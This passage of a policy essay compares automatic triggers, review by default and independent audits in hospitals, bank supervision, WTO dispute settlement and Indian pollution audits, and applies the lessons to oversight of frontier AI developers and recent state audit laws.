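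The bank law shows that independent approval can also fail to protect a threshold. Congress had no deposits to lose and debated the change in public, and the Congressional Budget Office had warned that the bill would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing. But the banks had lobbied for it, and the people who would bear the cost of a failure had little reason to follow the debate. Congress also made the 2006 change to the weapons rule, which tightened a threshold. An outside body is a useful check if it hears from others besides the party seeking relief.

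Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of its directors and have no financial stake in the company. This deserves only partial credit because the trust has no veto. Requiring the trustees' consent for any loosening of the policy would have little downside and would let them block changes they oppose.

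Version 3.0 gets partial credit for compensating safeguards because the reports and roadmap make risks more visible but don't require the company to reduce them. A promise to describe a model's dangers is hard to compare with a promise not to deploy a dangerous model. The promise to describe dangers is more likely to last and has already produced figures that outsiders can dispute, but it protects people only if someone acts on the reports.

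### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. This meets only the second test, and only partly, because a company could loosen a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 5 June and publish its justification on 1 July. The statute doesn't address how near a model was to the threshold, and it doesn't require anyone else's approval or anything in exchange for the change.

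Anthropic's own rule is stricter on this point, since the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The statute may not apply to most of the changes described here, because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary. OpenAI similarly keeps its *Preparedness Framework* separate from the framework it designated under the law. A company could therefore weaken the policy that contains its most demanding promises without having to explain the change to California, as long as its legal framework stayed the same.

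A waiting period would prevent last-minute loosening better than a duty to explain. Legislators could let a company tighten its thresholds immediately but require it to wait, say, 90 days before loosening them, and the looser thresholds would not apply to models already in training. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy could not then have applied to Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic would have had to defend against sophisticated insiders, delay the release or ask a regulator for a published exception. Exceptions are necessary because a threshold is sometimes plainly wrong, and waiting 90 days to correct it could do harm.

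Companies would dispute what counts as loosening a threshold, as Anthropic's May and July threshold changes suggest. A workable rule is to apply both the old and the new wording to every current model and every model in training. If any model would meet the old threshold but not the new one, or if the company can't tell, the change counts as loosening and has to wait.

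## Automatic triggers and review by default

A fixed threshold doesn't help if the decider never declares that a case has crossed it. Rule-makers can remove the need for that declaration in two ways. A mandatory trigger starts the review when an observable condition is met, without anyone having to decide. For example, the law may restrict a bank as soon as its capital falls below a set ratio. Review by default keeps a ban or safeguard in place until someone lifts it. For instance, a new drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it.

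Automatic triggers and review by default differ most when nobody acts. Suppose a review is compulsory for any AI model that scores above 50 on a test. If the company never runs the test, there is no score and no review. If the rule instead bars the release of every model until a reviewer has cleared it, an untested model stays unreleased, and the company has a reason to get the review done. Review by default takes more work, because someone has to clear the harmless cases too. Its effect also depends on who can override the default. For example, the Secretary of Defense usually saves weapons programmes that would otherwise be terminated by default.

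Hospitals, bank supervisors and trade negotiators have each replaced a discretionary step with an automatic one, which allows some comparison of the two.

### Hospital teams that staff have to call

Patients who collapse on ordinary hospital wards have often shown warning signs that staff acted on late or not at all. Many hospitals therefore have a rapid response team (also called a medical emergency team) of doctors and nurses with emergency or intensive care skills. Ward staff have criteria for calling the team, such as a pulse above 140 beats a minute or fewer than five breaths a minute, but the team comes only if one of them decides to call it.

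*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports the MERIT trial, in which investigators randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and the other 11 to carry on as before. After two months of baseline measurements, the 12 hospitals spent four months teaching staff when and how to call the team, using lectures, videos, posters and a copy of the criteria on every identity badge. For the next six months, the investigators counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care in both groups.

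Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without them. But their combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000, compared with 5.86 in the other hospitals, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. They did call for 95% of the qualifying patients whose hearts stopped, but a cardiac arrest is hard to overlook, and the team was meant to arrive before one happened.

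These percentages are unusually informative because the investigators themselves determined which patients met the criteria. For reviews of enhanced pathogens or AI models, outsiders usually know only about the cases that the decision-maker declared. The 30% leaves out patients who met the criteria but recovered on the ward, so it isn't the calling rate for everyone who met them.

Ward staff had no product to sell and no obvious reason to keep the team away. The trial doesn't establish why they didn't call, but some may have been busy, thought they could manage, or not noticed that a patient had met the criteria. A discretionary trigger can therefore miss most of the cases it was meant to catch, even if the person deciding gains little by staying silent.

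The missing calls may partly explain why the teams made no clear difference, but *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) gives the trial's size as the most likely reason. The investigators designed the trial to detect a 30% fall in bad outcomes, but these were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals, so the trial would have needed over 100 hospitals. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from 2.4 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients to 1.9 more. The hospitals without new teams also had cardiac arrest teams, which may have done much the same job.

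Hospitals can increase calls without automating them. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a single hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff. Its team received 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate, and fewer of those patients died in the long term. Patients recovering from major surgery probably need more calls than the average patient, so better training explains only part of the difference. But MERIT's 30% is not a fixed limit on how often staff will call when the decision is left to them.

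### Alerts that don't wait for a call

Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider that owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, removed the ward's decision to call. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how the system works:

1. Every hour, software uses each patient's records to estimate the risk of death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours.
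2. If the risk reaches 8%, an alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, who reviews the patient's chart.
3. The remote nurse contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor decides on treatment, and the remote nurse follows up to check that staff have kept to the programme's standards.

After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the system at the other 19 one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. This let Escobar and colleagues compare patients whose alerts reached a nurse (15,487 hospital stays) with patients who would have set off an alert if their hospital had already had the system (28,462 stays). Within 30 days of the alert, or of when it would have come, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time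 and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). Patients who never reached the threshold did no worse, so they don't seem to have been harmed by the extra attention given to those who did.

The comparison between MERIT and the Kaiser study is only indirect, so it doesn't establish that automatic triggers work and discretionary ones don't. The studies took place in different countries more than ten years apart and measured different outcomes. MERIT counted bad outcomes among all patients, whereas the Kaiser study measured deaths among patients already in danger. Besides changing the trigger, Kaiser also added remote nurses, rapid response nurses who were on duty around the clock with no patients of their own, and a procedure for urgent palliative care.

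The Kaiser study also wasn't randomised, apart from the order of the first three hospitals. The researchers found no consistent changes in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and they couldn't rule out a general improvement in the hospitals' culture. MERIT was too small to detect a 16% improvement. So the two studies could have produced these results even if both systems had helped patients about equally.

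A smaller British study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients on clinical outcomes* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), comes closer to a direct comparison. It looked at two ward areas in one hospital before and after the hospital introduced equipment that automatically told the rapid response team about abnormal vital signs. The team received 405 notifications for 2,139 patients before the change and 524 for 2,263 patients after it, or 22% more per patient. Deaths fell from 173 (8.1% of patients) to 147 (6.5%). Something else may have changed between the two periods, but the result suggests that the old arrangement had missed patients who needed help.

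Automatic alerts miss patients too. At Kaiser's threshold, the software identified 49% of those who went on to deteriorate. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that in the validation study behind Stanford Hospital's threshold for automatic alerts, only about one alert in five was correct, and the alerts caught about one in five of the patients who deteriorated. Staff should therefore remain free to call the team about anyone who worries them. MERIT's criteria included serious worry about a patient, and using automatic alerts doesn't require dropping that criterion.

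An alert also has to change what someone does. Escobar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which automatic alerts shortened hospital stays but didn't reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. In another study they cite, nurses largely ignored an automated score, partly because it produced too many alerts. Suppose ward staff call for 30 of 100 patients in danger and the team helps 27 of them. If software flags 50 of the 100 but clinicians respond to only half the alerts, the new system helps 25. Kaiser's remote nurses probably matter for this reason. They use their own judgment when they screen alerts, but they don't have a ward of other patients to look after, and they check whether anyone followed up.

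### Banks that supervisors were slow to close

American bank supervisors had a stronger reason to wait than nurses did. Closing a failing bank causes an immediate, visible loss and angers its owners, while a bank left open might recover. If it doesn't, the deposit insurance fund usually pays more than if the bank had been closed earlier. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) put the insurance funds' losses from the 1980s crisis at more than $125 billion.

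In its 1991 testimony to Congress, *Bank Supervision*, GAO reported that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators had used their strongest powers. GAO recommended "a tripwire system" that would require regulators to act forcefully in response to specific unsafe practices.

Congress passed a version of this idea, called prompt corrective action, the same year. It requires the regulator to take increasingly severe action based mainly on how far a bank's capital has fallen. Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the following ratios, which applied during the financial crisis. The first two compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so that risky loans count for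 more than safe bonds. Core capital is mostly shareholders' money.

| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, risk-weighted | Core capital to all assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Must carry out a plan to restore capital |
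| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank that falls short on any one of the three ratios drops to the lower category, even if the other two are strong. The closure rule comes close to review by default, since the regulator has to justify keeping the bank open rather than closing it.

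Congress left action on earlier warning signs mostly to the regulators' discretion. A companion provision required them to set standards for matters such as management, pay and loan quality, but let them decide whether to demand a plan from a bank that fell short.

### Why capital was a late signal

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the system's first severe test was the financial crisis. GAO counted 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and all of them caused losses to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without ever being classed as undercapitalised.

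The size of the losses is the best evidence that the trigger came too late. If a bank's assets are worth what its books record, closing it while it still has capital of 2% should cost the fund almost nothing. But the median loss on the 270 banks was 27.7% of assets. Some of this came from closing expenses and from selling loans in a bad market, and some banks probably lost more money while waiting to close. Even so, a gap of almost 30 percentage points is hard to explain unless the books had greatly overstated the banks' capital.

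Recorded capital falls late because a bank usually recognises a loss some time after the borrower gets into trouble. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and debts of 92, so its capital is 8. Borrowers stop paying on loans of 20, and the bank will eventually lose 10 of that. If it has recorded a loss of only 2 so far, its reported capital is 6 and it seems well capitalised by the simplest ratio, even though its loans are really worth 90, which is less than it owes.

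Banks also moved down the capital categories quickly. Of the 270 banks, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when prompt corrective action first applied to them, and nearly half of the 270 failed after being undercapitalised for two quarters or less. A run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank is faster still, and banks report their capital only quarterly.

Other figures gave earlier warning. GAO compared nonperforming loans as a share of assets at banks that later failed and at healthy banks.

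| | Banks that later failed | Healthy banks |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Late 2007 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Mid-2009 | 11.3% | 3.0% |

The difference was clear by the end of 2007, and most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. The failed banks had also put 59% of their lending into commercial property, compared with 39% at healthy banks.

Supervisors had noticed many of these problems. In a sample of 252 failed banks, more than 80% had been on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time between joining the list and failing was 631 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. Supervisors acted faster after June 2009. The automatic triggers therefore relied on a late signal, while supervisors could choose whether to act on earlier ones.

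The weakness was more in the trigger, a bank's capital level, than in how regulators applied it. A joint review by three inspectors general, published by Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately. It attributed the poor results to the reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn. In the 1990s, researchers had warned about relying on capital after one study found that most banks at serious risk of failing between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalised.

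It is harder to say whether the system was better than the discretion it replaced. Failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action cost the fund about the same share of assets as the 25 that hadn't. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated losses were one to three percentage points lower for those that had gone through it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing total losses with those of the 1980s would be misleading, because the crises differed and the government gave banks extensive other support after 2008.

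A mandatory trigger could help mainly by leading banks to hold extra capital, but a comparison of failed banks also leaves out any bank that survived because of it. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Regulators also found the closure rule useful because it helped state officials close banks when they were under pressure not to, and gave the FDIC time to find buyers. These benefits are plausible, but GAO relied on the regulators' word for them.

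GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on earlier signs of trouble. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system, and none ranked leaving it alone among their top three options. But earlier signals are less certain. In GAO's statistical model, banks that later failed without becoming undercapitalised had an average estimated risk of failure of about 20% over the next year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. If those estimates were accurate, four out of five banks with a 20% risk would survive the year. That level of risk is enough to justify an inspection or a limit on new lending, but not closing a bank.

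### Trade rulings that stand unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a cleaner example of what happens when rule-makers reverse a default. A government that thinks another has broken trade rules can ask for a panel to examine the case. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members could create a panel or adopt its report only if none of them objected. *Introduction: Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains that the accused government could therefore block a ruling against itself.

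When governments created the WTO in 1995, they reversed the rule. According to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, a book chapter on WTO procedure, members must now adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or there is a consensus against it. A consensus needs every member's agreement, and the government that won has no reason to give it, so the loser can no longer block a ruling by objecting. Governments that object must give their reasons in writing at least 10 days before the meeting to consider the report.

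Losing governments could instead appeal to a new Appellate Body of seven members. The WTO's founders kept the ordinary consensus rule for appointments, so a single government can block them. The United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear appeals. All seven seats are now empty. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the 100th time (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

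An appeals body with no members can't decide an appeal, and a report under appeal can't take effect. A losing government can therefore once again block a ruling by appealing it. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods worth about $370 billion. The United States appealed, the case has been pending ever since, and both the Trump and Biden administrations kept the tariffs, according to *이러려고 7년을 막았나* (2026), a Korean newspaper report by 도현정. A final ruling might not have ended the tariffs either, since the WTO can't force a government to comply.

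Brazil's challenge to additional American duties could end the same way. On 24 November 2026, WTO members considered its request for a panel, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The reversed default still prevents the United States from vetoing a panel indefinitely, but if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to a body with no members.

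WTO dispute settlement is weaker than it was, but governments still use it. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a "frustrating myth" that the system isn't functioning, while admitting that appealed judgments go "into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Members have brought 55 new disputes since appeals stopped, and losing governments don't always block a ruling when they can. WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, from March 2026, reports that in the previous two years members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and the parties settled eight other disputes themselves.

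Sixty-one members have also joined an interim arrangement under which they send appeals to arbitrators and promise not to file appeals that no one can hear. The arbitrators had resolved two appeals by March. But joining is voluntary, so a government that wants to keep its power to block can stay out.

The United States gives reasons for blocking appointments other than avoiding particular rulings. It argues that the Appellate Body created obligations that WTO members had never accepted, missed its 90-day deadline, let its own members keep hearing cases after their terms had ended, and treated its earlier decisions as binding precedent. Critics reply that its rulings limited the measures the United States uses to protect its industries, and that the United States wants to keep its freedom to act. Both accounts may be partly true.

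The American objections also suggest a drawback of the reversed default. Under GATT, a government could use its veto to protect a bad policy or to reject an interpretation it had never agreed to. The WTO removed both uses, and a consensus against a ruling is almost impossible to assemble. This left a government with a sincere complaint about the judges few options besides blocking appointments. A better design would have let members correct an interpretation for future cases without cancelling the current ruling.

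For almost 25 years, the reversed default still prevented losing governments from blocking rulings. Most people would consider a safety review successful if it worked that well for that long.

### Where choice moves next

In all three fields, making one step automatic left the outcome to depend on the next step that someone could still choose.

| Field | Step made automatic | Choice that remained | What went wrong there |
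|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Raising the alarm | Whether clinicians respond | In one study, nurses largely ignored the score |
| Banks | Action at low capital | When banks record losses, and whether supervisors act earlier | Capital fell late, and supervisors were slow to act on earlier signs |
| Trade | Adopting a ruling | Whether to appoint appeal judges | One government blocked every appointment |

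Inattention and delay can defeat an automatic trigger as thoroughly as deliberate evasion can. Evasion is a good explanation for only some of these cases. It fits a government that loses a case and appeals to a body with no members, but nurses who ignore a score are more likely to be overloaded. Some banks may have delayed recording losses to stay above a threshold, but GAO's figures would look much the same if the banks had been too optimistic.

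Before adopting a trigger, rule-makers can therefore check who could stop the process by doing nothing at each step, from the first measurement to the final consequence. At the WTO, this check would have identified the appointment of judges as the weak point, because it was the one essential step that still needed every member's consent.

### Conditions for an automatic trigger

An automatic trigger needs a signal that comes early enough for the response to help. Kaiser's software gives up to 12 hours' warning, enough time to move a patient to intensive care. Bank capital, by contrast, often fell only after the bank was beyond saving.

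How early a trigger can fire depends partly on how much disruption a false alarm causes. At Kaiser's threshold of 8%, up to eleven in twelve of the patients who set off an alert would not have deteriorated in the next 12 hours. This is acceptable because the immediate consequence is that a nurse reads a chart. If each alert had sent the patient straight to intensive care, Kaiser would have had to set the threshold much higher, and the alerts would have come later. A sensible trigger therefore leads to a mild response to an early signal and a more severe response to later, stronger evidence. Prompt corrective action also has responses that range from mild to severe, but all of its mandatory ones depend on the same late signal.

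The party under review also shouldn't control the measurement that triggers the review. Ward staff take a patient's pulse, but they have little reason to misreport it, and laboratory tests give the software separate evidence. But banks report their own capital and have some freedom over when to write down a loan. If the party under review has to supply the measurement, someone else should check it, and a missing or late measurement should count as crossing the threshold.

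Finally, an institution must be able to act once the trigger is met. It needs staff and legal powers, and the party under review must not be able to disable it. Kaiser employed nurses whose only job was to respond to alerts. The WTO's founders let any government block the appointment of appeal judges and set no rule for what would happen if none remained.

A rule for that situation could have preserved most of the reversed default. Suppose an appeal lapsed after a year without a hearing, and the panel's ruling then took effect. A government that blocked appointments would lose its own right to a hearing, so it would gain much less from doing so. A safety review could similarly require the activity to wait if the reviewers are missing. The company would then want the reviewing body to have enough staff. Opponents of the activity might try to keep it short of staff instead, so a court or a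 minister should be able to appoint temporary reviewers.

The triggers for frontier AI models meet only some of these conditions. Training compute is an early signal but an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, and developers usually run and judge the capability tests themselves. OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews happen by default, but the company controls those too.

A stronger arrangement would combine automatic triggers with review by default. Capability tests would start automatically when a model crossed a low compute threshold, and the developer could not use the model internally until an outside reviewer had confirmed the results. The reviewer would need access to the model as well as the developer's report.

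## Independent auditors and random checks

An outside reviewer is useful only if it reports what it finds, and a reviewer whose next contract depends on the company under review has a reason to report findings that favor the company. A field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, measured the effect of this incentive and tested a remedy.

### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

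In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. The rules looked fairly strict, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

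But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave most of them only a cursory review.

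To measure how unreliable the auditors were, the researchers hired engineering colleges to make unannounced backchecks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter (soot and dust), one of the pollutants measured, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and put 73% in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band.

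The true emissions didn't bunch, so most of this bunching can't have come from plants that had cleaned up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
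2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. They had engineering colleges backcheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

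False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors at these plants still misreported some results. For particulate matter, they put 39% of readings in the band just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14% there.

Several audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and these firms reported more truthfully on the plants under the new system. So the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for any field where qualified auditors are scarce.

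About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate is fairly sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how far pollution fell.

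The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. It had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less under a regulator that never punished anyone.

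### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together at the same plants, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each measure separately.

Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some weaker evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump elsewhere. Accuracy pay probably caused this, but its timing was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the start of the year. Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks had an effect of their own. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck at an ordinary plant reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

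Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some backchecks. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, a plant can still pay them on the side for a good report. And random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the measurements. This reasoning seems right, but the experiment didn't establish it. A government that adopts only the central pool can't cite Gujarat as proof that it works.

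Independent auditors made the reviews more thorough, but the reform had no clear effect on how many plants submitted an audit. All 473 plants appeared to be eligible, yet about 30% filed no report in a typical year. The filing rate under the new system was 70% in both years, compared with 74% and then 64% under the old one, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that did not file had closed or changed their products, while others disputed that the rule applied to them or risked a penalty.

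### Announced audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the simpler change of making an audit certain. His experiment covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the government normally audited about 4% of projects. Randomly chosen villages learned in advance that government auditors would examine their projects. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimate with the village's reported spending.

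The share of spending that was missing fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. The improvement was substantial, but more than two-thirds of the losses remained even though everyone knew the auditors were coming. Even a guaranteed audit may not uncover theft or lead to punishment.

Some of the misconduct also changed form. Olken found that officials on audited projects gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which is harder to detect from receipts and road samples. If auditors of AI developers always examine the same release tests, a company could similarly cut corners elsewhere, such as in internal use. Auditors should therefore be free to vary what they examine from year to year.

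Olken also encouraged villagers to monitor the projects themselves, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later built on his experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' participation considerably reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but not where there was one. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when a credible official is already doing it. This is only one paper, and employees of an AI company may behave differently from villagers. But it is a reason to strengthen whistleblower protections when introducing audits, in case staff assume that the auditors will catch everything.

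### How large the penalty has to be

The cost model can include audits. In the earlier version, a decider never triggers a review if the pause after a bad finding costs it more than its own share of the harm. Now suppose that auditors check some of the cases that the decider left unreviewed. The chance that they discover an eligible case is a, and the decider then pays a penalty F. Skipping the review costs the decider psL + aF on average, and holding it costs C + pK. The decider therefore triggers the review when

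p(sL − K) + aF > C.

Take a project with a 5% chance of a serious flaw (p), where the harm (L) is 100, the decider's share of it (s) is 0.2, the pause (K) costs 25 and the review (C) costs 1. The first term is 0.05 × (20 − 25), or −0.25, so the expected penalty aF must exceed 1.25. If auditors have a 10% chance of discovering the case, the penalty must exceed 12.5, or half the cost of the pause. More dangerous projects need larger penalties:

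| Chance of a flaw | Expected penalty must exceed | Penalty must exceed, at a 10% chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed, at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 35 | 7 |
| 100% | 6 | 60 | 12 |

The penalty has to rise with the chance of a flaw, because a likelier flaw makes the expensive pause likelier too. With a flat penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of discovery, the decider would submit every project with less than a 20% chance of a flaw and hold back the rest. Coverage would be high, because most projects are fairly safe, but the review would miss the most dangerous ones. A regulator can avoid this by setting larger penalties for projects that appeared more dangerous to the company, or by having auditors examine the most worrying exclusions more often.

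The chance of discovery is also lower than the share of cases that auditors examine. If they examine 20% of the excluded cases, recognise half the eligible ones and persuade a court to impose a penalty in half of those, a is 5%. The penalty for the first project must then exceed 25.

Suppose the pause in the model stands for a delay that costs an AI developer $250 million. The expected penalty for the first project would then have to exceed $12.5 million. A single fine under SB 53 is at most $1 million, so it would be too small even if discovery were certain. Lawsuits, lost customers and court orders also count towards F, and they are more likely if the auditor can publish its findings.

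### Plans for auditing AI developers

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the first American law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). From 2028, an outside auditor must report every year on whether a developer is following its own safety framework. A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

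California has started by regulating the auditors through two laws. The first, which took its final form on 9 September according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state by January 2028 to certify independent verification organisations that can test AI models for safety. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and convene experts on what should follow, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

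The experts' recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory third-party oversight among the new proposals, which suggests that the September laws don't by themselves require developers to hire a third party.

*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian news report, summarises the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI sent the governor in October. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to assess developers' safety claims and publish the results. OpenAI proposes a yearly audit of whether a company follows its published rules and the law, and separate technical checks of the evidence that its models are safe and its safeguards work.

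| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | What outsiders examine | What starts the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the developer's framework | The calendar, yearly |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Bill | The models | The calendar, every four months |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Safety of models; compliance with state law | The developer's choice, or another law |
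| California experts' plan | Recommendation | The models | Every stage of training, development and deployment |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | Anthropic's risk reports | A threshold, or a request from its trust |
| Anthropic's proposal | Proposal | Developers' safety claims | Risk reports, at least every six months |
| OpenAI's proposal | Proposal | Compliance; safety evidence | The calendar; signs of serious risk |

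OpenAI usefully distinguishes compliance from safety. A compliance audit is easier to do consistently, but a company with an undemanding framework can pass it every year, and the audit gives it another reason to keep the framework undemanding. The auditor would also have to interpret ambiguous wording, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In Gujarat, auditors measured plants against pollution limits that the state, not the plants, had set.

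The weak point of OpenAI's proposal is the trigger for technical checks, which would take place when serious risks arise during training, testing or internal use. If the company decides when a risk is serious, the trigger is another discretionary threshold. Checks at fixed stages, as the California experts recommend, would leave the company less choice.

### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an external review only if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report omits such information. This is a good rule because one person can add a review but can't remove one.

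The mandatory trigger's condition about models may not be met yet, because Anthropic based its November declaration about this threshold on expected progress rather than on a current model. Anthropic may still consider itself bound to get outside review, because the policy's plans for that threshold include it.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a way around this uncertainty by authorising the trust to request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their decision should not depend on what a bad finding would cost it. But these reviews happen only if the trustees request them, and outsiders may never learn what a private review found. Anthropic has also gone beyond its minimum requirements, since METR reviewed the August risk report before the company said it had met the threshold.

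### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic selects its own reviewers, but since April it has needed the trust's approval. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Because of the word "entirely", an organisation that gets 80% of its income from AI developers would still qualify.

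Even a nonprofit evaluator can feel this dependence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with companies so that they can keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The California experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. They also want it to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise.

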